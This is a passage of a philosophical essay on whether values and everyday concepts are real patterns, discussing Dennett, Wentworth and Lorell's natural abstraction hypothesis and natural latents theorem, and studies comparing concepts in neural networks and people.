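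Väyrynen thinks shapelessness has little to do with values. We may be equally unable to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the word "painful", or to define "horse" or "red" in other terms. Biologists who study the forms of organisms have the same difficulty. Removing one gene may make no difference to how an animal develops, because other genes do the same job, so they may not be able to define a bodily structure by the genes or molecules that produce it. People don't conclude from this that pains, horses and bodily structures are unreal.

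Cruelty can be a real pattern even though cruel acts have no obvious physical feature in common. The many ways of placing the order in Dennett's stockbroker example have none in common either. Knowing that someone is cruel also helps us predict what will happen. If we learn that the foreman is cruel, we can expect his apprentices to avoid him and some to leave, and he may well bully waiters too.

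Cruelty is what Williams called a thick concept: it both describes an act and evaluates it. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", describe much less. If we learn only that the foreman did something wrong yesterday, we can predict very little, since he might have stolen a hammer or lied to his wife. The argument from prediction is therefore much stronger for cruelty than for wrongness in general.

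### A strange object on a television

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell look for a pattern in what a person's brain finds rewarding, rather than in acts or the use of words. They begin *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) by noting that people seem to learn about their own values much as they learn about other things, but that it is unclear what they could be learning about.

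Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television that shows a computer-generated video of an unfamiliar object, which they call a squirgle. No squirgle exists outside the video, but viewers can recognise it when it reappears, discover a scratch on it, and predict that a shiny spot will still be there later. They say the squirgle is a thing to exactly the extent that the images are easier to compress as many views of one object. Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense, because many books and films depict the same boy.

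Wentworth and Lorell think that people see their own values through the brain's reward signals, and that a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes those signals. This applies Dennett's test to reward signals instead of a bit map. They acknowledge that someone's signals might not compress this way, and that a sceptic about that person's values would then be right.

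They use the comparison to answer two questions:

- *When do someone's values change, and when does she only learn more about them?* If the screen shows one squirgle for an hour and a different one afterwards, the squirgle has changed. If a viewer notices a patch that was there all along, only his beliefs have changed. Having children may change what a person finds rewarding for years, and so change her values. But someone who thought he wanted power at any price, and finds that he is squeamish about crushing people to get it, has probably learned something that was already true of him.
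- *Which signals should she ignore?* If half the screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the television is broken, because televisions often break like that. Someone who feels a rush from a drug can similarly conclude that the drug has interfered with her rewards, and not that her values have suddenly changed.

The drug example is less convincing than the television example. One commenter on the post observes that some users say they love and value the drug, while others say it has hijacked them, and thinks the difference lies in how people feel about the idea of themselves taking it. Compression could help settle some cases, since a craving that conflicts with everything else a person finds rewarding would make her values harder to describe. But after ten years of addiction, the shortest description of her rewards might well include the drug.

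Another commenter gives the example of rats that dislike very salty water until they are short of salt, and then like it. Their rewards change, but it seems better to say that they valued a healthy balance of salt all along. A reply in the discussion accepts this and says that values have changed only when two sets of values compress the signals better than one. This criterion is clear, but the result depends on how much of a life we have recorded. If we observed the rats for only one day on either side of the change, mentioning the balance of salt might not make our description any shorter.

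A further thought experiment raises doubts about treating reward signals as the only data about values. Someone's brain loses all its reward signals, and she receives a device for programming new ones. She would probably use it to restore her pleasure in solving problems and her disgust at eating bugs. If so, she still has values without the signals, and uses them to decide which signals to program. A defender of the post compares her to an engineer who restores a lost database from temporary copies. The copies are useful in an emergency, but the database is normally the authority.

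The comparison explains how her values could survive, but not why we should leave out the copies when we look for the pattern. Dennett's test applies to any data, so we could also include her plans, her regrets and what she says she cares about. This would give us a fuller description of her values that would not disappear when the signals did.

### In what sense such values are real

One commenter thinks that the post mixes up three things that "real" could mean when applied to someone's values:

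- *They correspond to something in the physical world.* Perfect knowledge of that world would then remove all uncertainty about them.
- *They correspond to something in some domain, though not necessarily a physical one.* The domain might be mathematics or the world of the Harry Potter books, and perfect knowledge of it would remove all uncertainty about them.
- *They help someone predict what she will sense or feel next.* Some uncertainty about them might then remain whatever anyone observed.

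The commenter says that Wentworth and Lorell argue only that values help us predict. The comparison with Harry Potter suggests that values also belong to some domain of their own, and the word "real" in the title suggests that they are part of the physical world.

A reply in the discussion argues that science is full of quantities that help us predict, even though no observation can completely determine them. For example, in a simple statistical model of a gas, the temperature determines how widely the speeds of the particles vary. Even if we knew the velocity of every particle, we could only estimate the temperature, though in a box of 10<sup>24</sup> atoms the uncertainty would be less than one part in a trillion.

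The reply adds that we can always imagine a fictional world in which such a quantity can be looked up, such as a number in a computer program. This makes it very easy for something to belong to a domain, since we can invent one for any useful quantity. It seems better to say that values are real in the way Dennett thinks beliefs are. But values may be much vaguer than a temperature. If we estimated a temperature from only a hundred measurements of velocity in one direction, rather than from 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, we would typically be wrong by about 14%. A person's reward signals are noisier and her values more complicated, so there may often be no fact about exactly how she would trade one value against another.

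Even so, "values" here means only what someone actually wants, as opposed to what she thinks she wants. Wentworth and Lorell can say that the man was wrong about his own values before he discovered his squeamishness. But suppose that the foreman's rewards have consistently come from other people's humiliation for forty years. On the best description of his signals, he values humiliating people, and no further data about those signals will show that he should stop.

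### A good model of a bad practice

Suppose a historian studies a slaveholding society whose members call some of their slaves insolent and punish them for it. At first she can't see what looking up too quickly has in common with answering too slowly. After reading enough letters and court records, she understands what the slaveholders resent and can predict almost every use of the word. By Dennett's test, "insolent" captures a real pattern in what the slaveholders say and do, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to punish the slaves.

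The historian could model how a humane society uses the word "cruel" equally well. That model's accuracy would give her no more reason to avoid cruelty than the first model's accuracy gives her to punish insolence. A pattern that predicts value judgements does not show that they are correct or binding on anyone, and a person or machine that predicts them accurately need not act on them.

We can't derive even a modest "ought" just from what people want and what they must do to get it. A man who wants to poison his neighbour may need to buy arsenic, but it does not follow that he ought to buy it. At most, he ought either to buy the arsenic or to give up his plan, and he should clearly give up the plan. The inference seems to work when a woman wants to catch a train and can do so only by leaving now. Papineau (1999) reports that he once took such inferences for granted, since facts about what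 people want and how they can get it pose no problem for a scientific view of the world, but a paper by the philosopher John Broome persuaded him that they don't work.

A defender of Dennett could reply that norms are already part of the pattern, because we rely on them whenever we take the intentional stance. But these are mostly norms of consistency, which the slaveholders may follow perfectly well. The historian has to know what the slaveholders treat as reasons, but she does not have to agree that they are reasons.

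A more promising reply is that people's moral practice includes correcting their own judgements. We stop calling the doctor cruel when we learn why she used the needle. Slaveholders who tell themselves that slaves hardly feel pain or grief may have to condemn what they do, by their own standards, once they learn the truth. In that case, the best description of their values would already imply that some of their judgements are mistaken. This reply is close to Dennett's suggestion that ethics should rest on what people are like and what they might want to become. It could justify a great deal of moral criticism, since cruel practices often depend on false beliefs about the victims. But it fails against someone who knows all the facts, has perfectly consistent values and still enjoys hurting people.

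McDowell might say that the gap appears only to someone who looks at morality from outside. When a person who understands cruelty from within sees that an act is cruel, he already sees a reason not to do it, so he doesn't classify the act first and then wonder whether to care. This is probably a good description of how decent people think. But the slaveholder also sees a reason to punish as soon as he sees insolence. Both understand their own concepts from within, so we need something more to say that one sees clearly and the other doesn't.

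Other philosophers hold that goodness may be a natural property, which people could discover as chemists discovered that water is H2O. If being good consisted in helping people live well, for example, the relevant data would be about how their lives go, not what they call good. The historian could then conclude that the slaveholders were wrong, however predictable they were. This view is the best hope for anyone who wants goodness to be a real pattern. But we can't identify which property is goodness by compressing data. Records of human lives contain many patterns, including how much people suffer and how obedient they are, and we need a moral argument to show that suffering matters and obedience for its own sake does not.

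Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, another non-cognitivist, don't think any fact is missing. They hold that condemning cruelty is partly taking an attitude towards it, so they aren't surprised that the historian can predict other people's attitudes without sharing them. They also think moral argument can be rational even if it doesn't track a natural kind. Blackburn says we should worry if we react differently to two cases and can't point to any difference between them. Deciding which natural facts make an act cruel, he writes, "means moralizing, and bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused".

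If Blackburn and Gibbard are right, moral judgements can be worth arguing about even if goodness is not a pattern. Critics of bear-baiting could point to the bear's pain and ask why it mattered less than a dog's. They were not trying to predict how their neighbours would use the word "cruel". If they had predicted it perfectly, they would have learned that most of their neighbours disagreed with them.

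## When two predictors must share concepts

A pattern can be real and still go unused. Jones got rich without noticing the order that Brown found in the same dots. So even if beliefs, persons and cruelty are real patterns, a different mind might predict the world well without any of them. We would need a reason to expect that mind to adopt them, such as that a good predictor can't avoid them, or could avoid them only with great difficulty.

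### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth proposed such a reason in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). His natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

- *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
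- *Convergence.* A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a huge number of vibrating atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters to the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical. He hoped to test them with an algorithm that would work like a thermometer for abstractions. Researchers would point it at some part of the world and see whether familiar concepts came out. He thought the third claim needed theorems as well as experiments.

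Convergence could hold in a weaker form, in which each subject has a manageable number of useful sets of concepts, including the human one, rather than a single natural set. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts only this weaker view, because rival schools of scientists often describe the same phenomenon in different terms. On that view, alignment researchers would still have to search an AI system for the human set.

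### Mediation and redundancy

Two theories can make exactly the same predictions and yet have completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Identical predictions therefore don't guarantee shared concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this problem and prove a theorem about when two predictors must share concepts.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both observe two things, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, such as two distant chunks of a gas. Each model contains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the agent uses to explain the observations. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

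The theorem depends on two conditions that a latent Λ may meet:

- *Mediation.* Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other: *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Either part is enough to determine Λ: *H*(Λ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) = *H*(Λ | *X*<sub>2</sub>) = 0. Here *H*(Λ | *X*) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows *X*.

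A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly meets them. We can measure it in any chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn practically nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk from those in another.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's if it is natural, and only if it is. They make three assumptions:

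- Alice and Bob predict the same observations, so they give the same probability to every possible combination of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. They may disagree about anything else.
- They divide these observations into the same two parts.
- Each agent's latent mediates between the parts, so it explains everything that the parts have in common.

To prove the "if" direction, suppose that Alice's latent can be "hot" or "cold" and that Bob's latent doesn't determine which. Given Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so the first would sometimes indicate "hot" while the second indicated "cold". But by redundancy they always agree, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's. For the "only if" direction, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use a complete record of the first part as his latent, since that trivially mediates. If Alice's latent has to be a function even of this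 record, the first part alone must determine it. The same argument applies to the second part.

The guarantee may amount to little. If Bob's latent lists the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk of gas, the temperature is a function of that list. The theorem ensures that Bob has this information, but he may never have calculated the temperature, may have no separate variable for it, and need not care about it. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, the match is much closer, because each latent is then a function of the other.

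Wentworth and Lorell also give informal reasons to expect minds to settle on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which suits a predictor that can pass only limited information from one stage of its reasoning to the next. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which suits a predictor that can't rely on any single input. These reasons are plausible, but they aren't part of the theorem.

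### Two batches of a thousand flips

Suppose Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every probability of heads from 0 to 100% equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch helps her predict the second only as evidence of the bias, so if she already knew the bias, the first batch wouldn't improve her prediction.

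The bias meets the redundancy condition only approximately, because either batch of flips alone gives only an estimate of it. If a coin lands heads with probability *p*, the share of heads in *n* flips has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a fair coin and a batch of 1,000 flips, this is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points.

To get a precise result, Wentworth and Lorell use a cruder quantity, the median of a batch, which shows only whether heads or tails came up more often. The medians of the two batches differ for roughly 1.8% of coins, nearly all of them close to fair. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other.

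The theorem allows for such errors. If a latent mediates with an error of *a* bits, and a quantity is redundant with an error of *b* bits, then someone who knows the latent has at most *a* + 2*b* bits of uncertainty about the quantity. For the coin, this bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So any model that fully explains what the two batches have in common must contain nearly all the information about which side came up more often, even if it describes the coin by its shape or with concepts that people don't have.

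The median is not itself a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. Even when both are known to be mostly heads, the number of heads in one still helps predict the number in the other. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit.

These conditions are stricter than compressibility. An informative natural latent always makes the data compressible, at least on average, because we can state the latent once instead of repeating its information for each part. But many compressible patterns are not natural latents. Suppose a cheat fakes Carol's first batch by choosing ten results at random and repeating them a hundred times, then flips a fair coin for the second. Stating the ten results once saves 990 bits, so they pass Dennett's test. But the second batch is independent of the first, so Bob needs no latent to explain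 how the two are related, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any latent he does use contains the ten results.

The sphere around Dennett's lost socks fails in the same way. If we split the socks into two piles, the pile without the Oxford sock gives no evidence that the sphere is centred beneath the Atlantic.

The faked batch also shows why Alice and Bob must divide their observations in the same way. If we split the batch into its first 500 results and its last 500, the ten repeated results become an exact natural latent, because either half reveals them and, once we know them, we can learn nothing more from either half.

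### Agents who almost agree

No two real agents give exactly the same probability to everything. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a case in which two agents' predictions are nearly equal but their latents are not.

A line carries messages of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the line works and the output matches the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2<sup>−50</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The message is very nearly a natural latent for Alice. Bob expects almost no connection between input and output, so an empty latent is very nearly natural for him. Their latents differ by a million bits, although the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits.

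If Alice and Bob can compare an input with its output, they will soon stop disagreeing. Each matching bit doubles the odds in favour of Alice's view, so after sixty matches Bob should consider it about a thousand times more likely than his own. The counterexample is more worrying when evidence is scarce. Even then, one commenter on the post observes that researchers who read about a single decisive experiment may be right to change their concepts drastically. We therefore shouldn't want latents to survive every small update.

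The post also offers a partial fix. If both agents construct their latents by a certain resampling method, they still disagree about how likely each value of the latent is, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the messages. The general version of this result weakens as the number of parts grows.

*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* describes a more favourable case. Suppose an investor predicts share prices with a weighted average of several models. If a variable such as market conditions remains a natural latent however she changes the weights, it is approximately a natural latent in every model. But this condition fails if one of the models outputs random prices.

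### What nobody can measure

Even Nozick's Martians, who seem to need no summaries because they predict people particle by particle, would have to know where the particles are. They can't get that information from computing power.

In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth treats a gas as a set of billiard balls bouncing in a box. Small differences in how two balls collide become large differences in where they go next. If an observer knows every position to one part in a trillion and her uncertainty doubles with each collision, then after about forty collisions she no longer knows where any of the balls are. In a real gas, the uncertainty would grow faster. A faster computer would not help, and measuring a thousand times more precisely would let her follow the balls for only ten more collisions.

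She can still predict the total energy, because collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the amount. Wentworth concludes that even a superintelligence would predict such a gas the way a human physicist does, by measuring its energy and treating everything else as random.

He makes the same point with functions that turn a million input bits into a single output bit. Such a function is like a machine that reads a million switches and either lights a lamp or doesn't. Its builder tossed a coin for each combination of switches to decide whether the lamp would light. An observer who has the full list of these decisions but can't see fifty of the switches is left with about 10<sup>15</sup> possible combinations. The lamp is on in almost exactly half of them, so her prediction is hardly better than a guess. Nearly all possible rules for the lamp are like this. An exception is the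 rule that the lamp lights when most of the switches are on. If the switches are set at random, the fifty she can't see will make her prediction wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

The concepts that remain useful to observers with imperfect information are therefore those that depend little on any particular detail. A conserved quantity can fail to meet this condition. A commenter on the post imagines a row of coins and a law of nature that turns over an even number of them at every step. Whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes, but it is not a natural latent, because anyone who misses a single coin cannot tell which it is.

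Wentworth's argument works well for gases but is weaker where fine detail remains predictable, as in the orbits of planets over long periods, or in the Game of Life, where an observer can know the state of every cell exactly. It also doesn't establish that beliefs are among the quantities that stay forecastable, though they may well be. The molecules in a woman's brain change places constantly, but she believes for decades that Paris is in France, and many separate things she says and does reveal that belief. However, nobody has derived beliefs from the physics of brains as physicists derive temperature from the motion of molecules.

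### How human brains find cats

Gładziejewski asks how people come to have their everyday concepts. He argues that human brains extract real patterns from sensory signals, much as he chose between descriptions of sixteen digits. They look for the model that takes the fewest bits in total, counting both the model and what must be added to recover the data from it. With an ideal code, something with probability *P* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *P* bits to state. The most probable model given the data therefore gives the shortest total description, so compressing data and inferring its causes are the same task.

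Suppose a man sees a tail and an ear moving together behind a sofa. He might initially give a probability of 1/8 to a cat being there and 1/64 to two unrelated objects. A cat would produce what he sees with probability 1/4, and unrelated objects would do so with probability 1/256. The cat explanation therefore takes 3 + 2 = 5 bits, and the unrelated objects take 6 + 8 = 14. The 9-bit difference makes the cat 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, times as probable as the unrelated objects.

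Brains presumably can't do such calculations exactly, but according to predictive processing, a theory Dennett endorsed late in his career, they approximate them. Higher levels of the brain predict sensory input, lower levels send back the errors, and the brain adjusts its model to reduce the errors without making the model needlessly complicated. Gładziejewski uses this theory to explain why people see cats instead of an object made of a cat's whiskers, a pizza crust and the dust on a cupboard. A cat's paws help us predict where its tail will go, but we can't predict anything about the crust from the whiskers. Such an object would also do badly on Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, since no single fact about it can be recovered from each of its parts.

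The patterns that Gładziejewski describes are primarily patterns in sensory input. He imagines a person's twin, a brain in a vat that receives the same signals from a supercomputer. The twin would find the same doors and cats, although its signals have different causes. This fits the theorem, which requires the agents to share their observations but not the hidden causes behind them. Two minds in the same world therefore have less reason to share concepts if their senses differ.

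Gładziejewski calls the manifest image "a view from somewhere", because people settle on the compressions that suit their aims and limitations. Evolution, childhood and learning shape what kinds of model a brain can build, as does the need to reduce prediction errors. He also suggests that some everyday properties depend more on the observer than others do. Someone's sense of where a baby is mostly describes the baby, while her sense that it is cute partly reflects how she expects to feel. Another mind would have much more reason to share her concept of location than her concept of cuteness.

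### Different senses and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share concepts, this is almost entirely because the minds themselves are alike. It describes four ways in which they could differ:

- *Senses.* A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue.
- *Surroundings.* Someone from a remote island without computers won't have the concept of a laptop.
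- *Limits.* A system with plenty of memory can do without concepts that a smaller one needs, while a tarantula will never grasp the concept of Bulgaria, however many lectures on Bulgarian history it attends.
- *Goals.* Honeybees respond to a dance that indicates where the flowers are. People needed years of study to understand it, because it was of no use to them.

If we restrict the hypothesis to minds that are alike in all four respects, it amounts to little more than the claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

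The post uses a game to isolate the effect of goals. The board has 36 squares, each black or white at random, and a player moves a cursor around it and can change the colour of the square the cursor is on. Player A scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. B scores points for making the outer rim white and the inner 16 squares black. If A has unlimited memory, it can store a separate instruction for each colour of each square, 72 in all. If it has to use a short program, it will form the concepts of a top half and a bottom half and need only four instructions. With the same limits and the same board, B will form the concepts of a rim and a middle.

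One commenter agrees that minds need mostly the same surroundings to converge but rejects the other restrictions. In the commenter's view, different senses make convergence harder but not impossible. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. Different limits or goals shouldn't prevent convergence either, if the minds are highly capable and their goals require general competence. The commenter says the hypothesis would be false if such minds failed to converge. Such minds could in principle manage without natural abstractions, but only with enormous amounts of computation or data.

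This makes the hypothesis narrower but testable. The board game is not a counterexample, because neither player needs general competence. The theorem also gives no reason to expect the players to share concepts. The colours are random, so knowing one part of the board doesn't help predict another, and there is no informative natural latent. The top half of the board matters only because of how A scores points.

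Many human concepts may be of this kind. A weed is a plant growing where a gardener doesn't want it, and a botanist from another planet could describe every plant in the garden without the concept. But she would need it to predict which plants the gardener will pull up. Another commenter makes a similar point by putting both players on the same board. Once B starts repainting the middle squares, A has to understand what B is doing to predict the colours. Even concepts that depend on human goals are therefore useful for predicting people. This is probably the best reason to expect a very different mind to learn them, though it applies only as far as that mind needs to make such predictions.

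### What counts as the same gas

Temperature is the standard example of a natural abstraction, but even thermodynamics depends partly on the observer's choices. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists count the microscopic arrangements that fit the same large-scale description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and physicists have to divide them into small cells before counting, which is called coarse-graining. The motion of the molecules doesn't determine how to choose the cells, so a critic might conclude that the large-scale description reflects the physicist's choices rather than a property of the gas.

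The size of the cells matters little. Halving every cell doubles the count for every large-scale state, which adds the same amount to every entropy and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

The choice of large-scale description matters more. Suppose a partition separates two gases that differ in only one property, and only Alice has an instrument that can detect it. When someone removes the partition, Alice finds that the gases mix and the entropy rises, while Bob finds that nothing has happened, and neither has made a mistake.

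The theorem doesn't apply here because Alice observes something that Bob doesn't. After the gases have mixed, Alice can measure their proportions in any chunk, so the proportions are a natural latent for her, but Bob has no data about them. The observer affects which latents are natural through the theorem's assumptions about what the agents observe and how they divide it up. Once those are settled, the rest is mathematics.

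Which concepts are useful also depends on the timescale. A molecule of ordinary air travels for roughly a ten-billionth of a second between collisions. A creature that lived for only a hundredth of that time would find the paths of single molecules more useful than temperature.

Critics also object that temperature has no single physical basis. In a gas, it depends on how fast the molecules move, but radiation has a temperature too, without any molecules. This is compatible with natural latents, since neither condition restricts what a latent consists of. If the gas and the radiation in an oven are in equilibrium, we can find the temperature from either one, so the second physical basis gives us another way to recover the same quantity.

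These objections count against the idea that every possible mind would form the same concepts. They are weaker against the claim that minds will share many concepts if they observe the world at similar scales and with overlapping instruments.

### Cruelty in the workshop and the restaurant

According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, what people value depends on things like trees, cars and other people, not directly on particles. Many of these inputs to human values may be natural abstractions, and a person is a good candidate. We could learn most of what we would need to know about a woman's memories, tastes and debts from any month of her life, and this information explains much of what one month has in common with the next. But a mind could have an excellent concept of a person without having a concept of cruelty.

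To apply the two conditions to cruelty, we need observations and a way to divide them. We could take one record of how the foreman treats his apprentices and another of how he treats waiters. His cruelty fails to mediate between the records because it doesn't fully explain what they have in common, since both may also show that he is impatient or short of money. But the coin example shows that a quantity needs only redundancy to appear in every adequate model. If either record alone were enough to establish that the foreman is cruel, anyone who could fully explain the connection between the records would have that information.

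The guarantee weakens quickly as the records become less reliable. Suppose that half of all foremen are cruel, so that there is one bit of uncertainty about each. If either record alone lets us judge correctly 99% of the time, a perfect mediator leaves at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether a foreman is cruel. If we can judge correctly only 90% of the time, the limit rises to 0.94 bits. Other minds might still form the concept, but the theorem would give us almost no reason to expect it. Larger records would help, just as 1,000 flips reveal a coin's bias better than ten.

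We could instead divide people's verdicts, for example by splitting one community into two groups at random. We could probably predict a good deal about how one group uses the word "cruel" from how the other uses it, but may be able to predict much less between two distant cultures. What a particular community condemns is therefore a better candidate for a natural latent than what humanity condemns.

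However, "insolent" as slaveholders used it would do equally well. A historian could learn what they meant by the word from their letters alone or from their court records alone, and anyone who fully explained how the letters and the records were related would also have to know that meaning.

Goodness itself is harder to fit into the theorem, because we have no separate record from which two agents could recover it. Alice and Bob could agree about the probability of everything anyone will ever do, feel or say, and still disagree about whether the foreman should stop.

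## What trained AI systems show about shared concepts

Researchers can test whether different minds share concepts by training neural networks and comparing their internal representations with human categories. But most networks are trained on things that people wrote or labelled. A language model trained on thousands of gardening books will have the concept of a weed because gardeners wrote about weeds, and it might never have formed that concept from data about plants alone. A concept that a network may have copied from people is therefore much weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than one it formed independently.

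An alignment researcher who wants to state a system's goals in terms of the system's own concept of a person can use a copied concept. But evidence from copied concepts won't help her much to predict whether a system that learned mainly from its own experience would have that concept.

### The neighbours of a picture and its caption

A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Inputs that the network treats alike have points close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, they converge on the same arrangement of points, even if some learn from images and others from text. The paper argues that few arrangements suit many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks tend towards simple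 solutions.

Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest. The score is the share of these neighbours that match. With the 1,024 pairs they used, unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

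Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network's size can inflate some measures of similarity. Networks that represent each input with more numbers look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances to score well. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled pairs produced.

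They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On one measure of the whole arrangement, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart things are.

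*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even this agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both kinds of network pick it. With millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million, the score for one pair of vision and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. This is still far above chance, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

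When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is similarly coarse. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words. The trend that Huh and colleagues reported also weakened, as recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge are not correspondingly more similar to vision networks.

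This result undermines the claim that networks converge on one complete representation of reality, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they share folk concepts. "Car" is a coarse category, and two minds can both have it even if one thinks a red Fiat is most like a red Ford and the other thinks it is most like a blue Fiat. The result is more worrying for concepts that depend on fine distinctions, such as the one between friendly teasing and bullying, which may look much the same in a photograph.

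The vision network in the main comparison learned from images without captions, so it cannot have copied its categories from text. However, people took the photographs, and they tend to frame whole objects, such as a lighthouse, so the images may already reflect human categories. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that think as people do, which could also make networks converge on human-like representations.

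*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what converges across models, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calls the notion of convergence underspecified. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes ranking tests of convergence from strong to weak and describing what two models share by which tests they pass together. This seems sensible, because two models can group items into the same categories but place them at different distances from one another.

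### Red, orange and the freedom of speech

Huh and colleagues also describe a case in which copying is less likely. They measured how often colours occur near one another in small photographs, compared with chance. If red and orange each appear in 10% of places, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, they do so four times as often as expected by chance. The logarithm of this ratio, here 2 bits, is their pointwise mutual information. When Huh and colleagues arranged the colours so that pairs with higher values were closer together, the result resembled the way people perceive colours. Language models trained only on text arrange colours in roughly the same way.

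A sunset has red next to orange whether or not anyone describes it. Photographs therefore provide a separate source for the relations between colors, which language models might have copied from people. This is good evidence for color, a simple domain, but it does not show that more complicated concepts can be found in the same way.

The mathematical argument behind the example assumes that images and text are perfect records of the same events, with one description for each image. Things would then occur together equally often in both, and networks that learned these frequencies would arrive at the same representation. The natural latent theorem similarly assumes that two agents observe the same things. Real images and text break this assumption. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to convey in a picture. Moral concepts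 are probably more like freedom of speech than like colours. A network that never read any text would have to discover them from what people do.

### The odd one out

Psychologists can map someone's concepts of objects by showing her three at a time and asking which is least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Researchers have collected 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

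In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues gave the same task to text-only AI models and to multimodal models, which also take images. They collected 4.7 million judgements from the models and found a small set of 66 dimensions that predicted them. People could interpret these dimensions, which grouped objects much as people do and corresponded to activity in several regions of the human brain. Xinhua (2025) reports that the multimodal models matched human choices more consistently than the text-only models did.

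By Dennett's criterion, these judgements contain a real pattern. There are about a billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854. A table that scores each object on 66 dimensions has only about 122,000 entries, yet it predicts choices that nobody has recorded. But this is little evidence that the models discovered the pattern independently. Language models are trained on many recipes and shopping lists that mention tomatoes and milk, and multimodal models are also trained on pictures that people have described. Du and colleagues show that the models acquired something close to the human pattern, but the models could have copied it from this material.

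Models reproduce some parts of human concepts better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' representations of about 4,442 words. Models trained only on language came close to people except on features related to the senses and movement. We would expect this of models that learn from what people write, since an experienced cook, for example, may know how dough feels when it is ready without ever having put it into words.

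### Robins and penguins

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models sort things into the same categories as people and whether they treat robins as more typical birds than penguins, as people did in Rosch's experiments. They used ratings that Rosch and others had collected from people for 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and clothing. They examined more than forty models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), but couldn't include models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose internal representations are not public.

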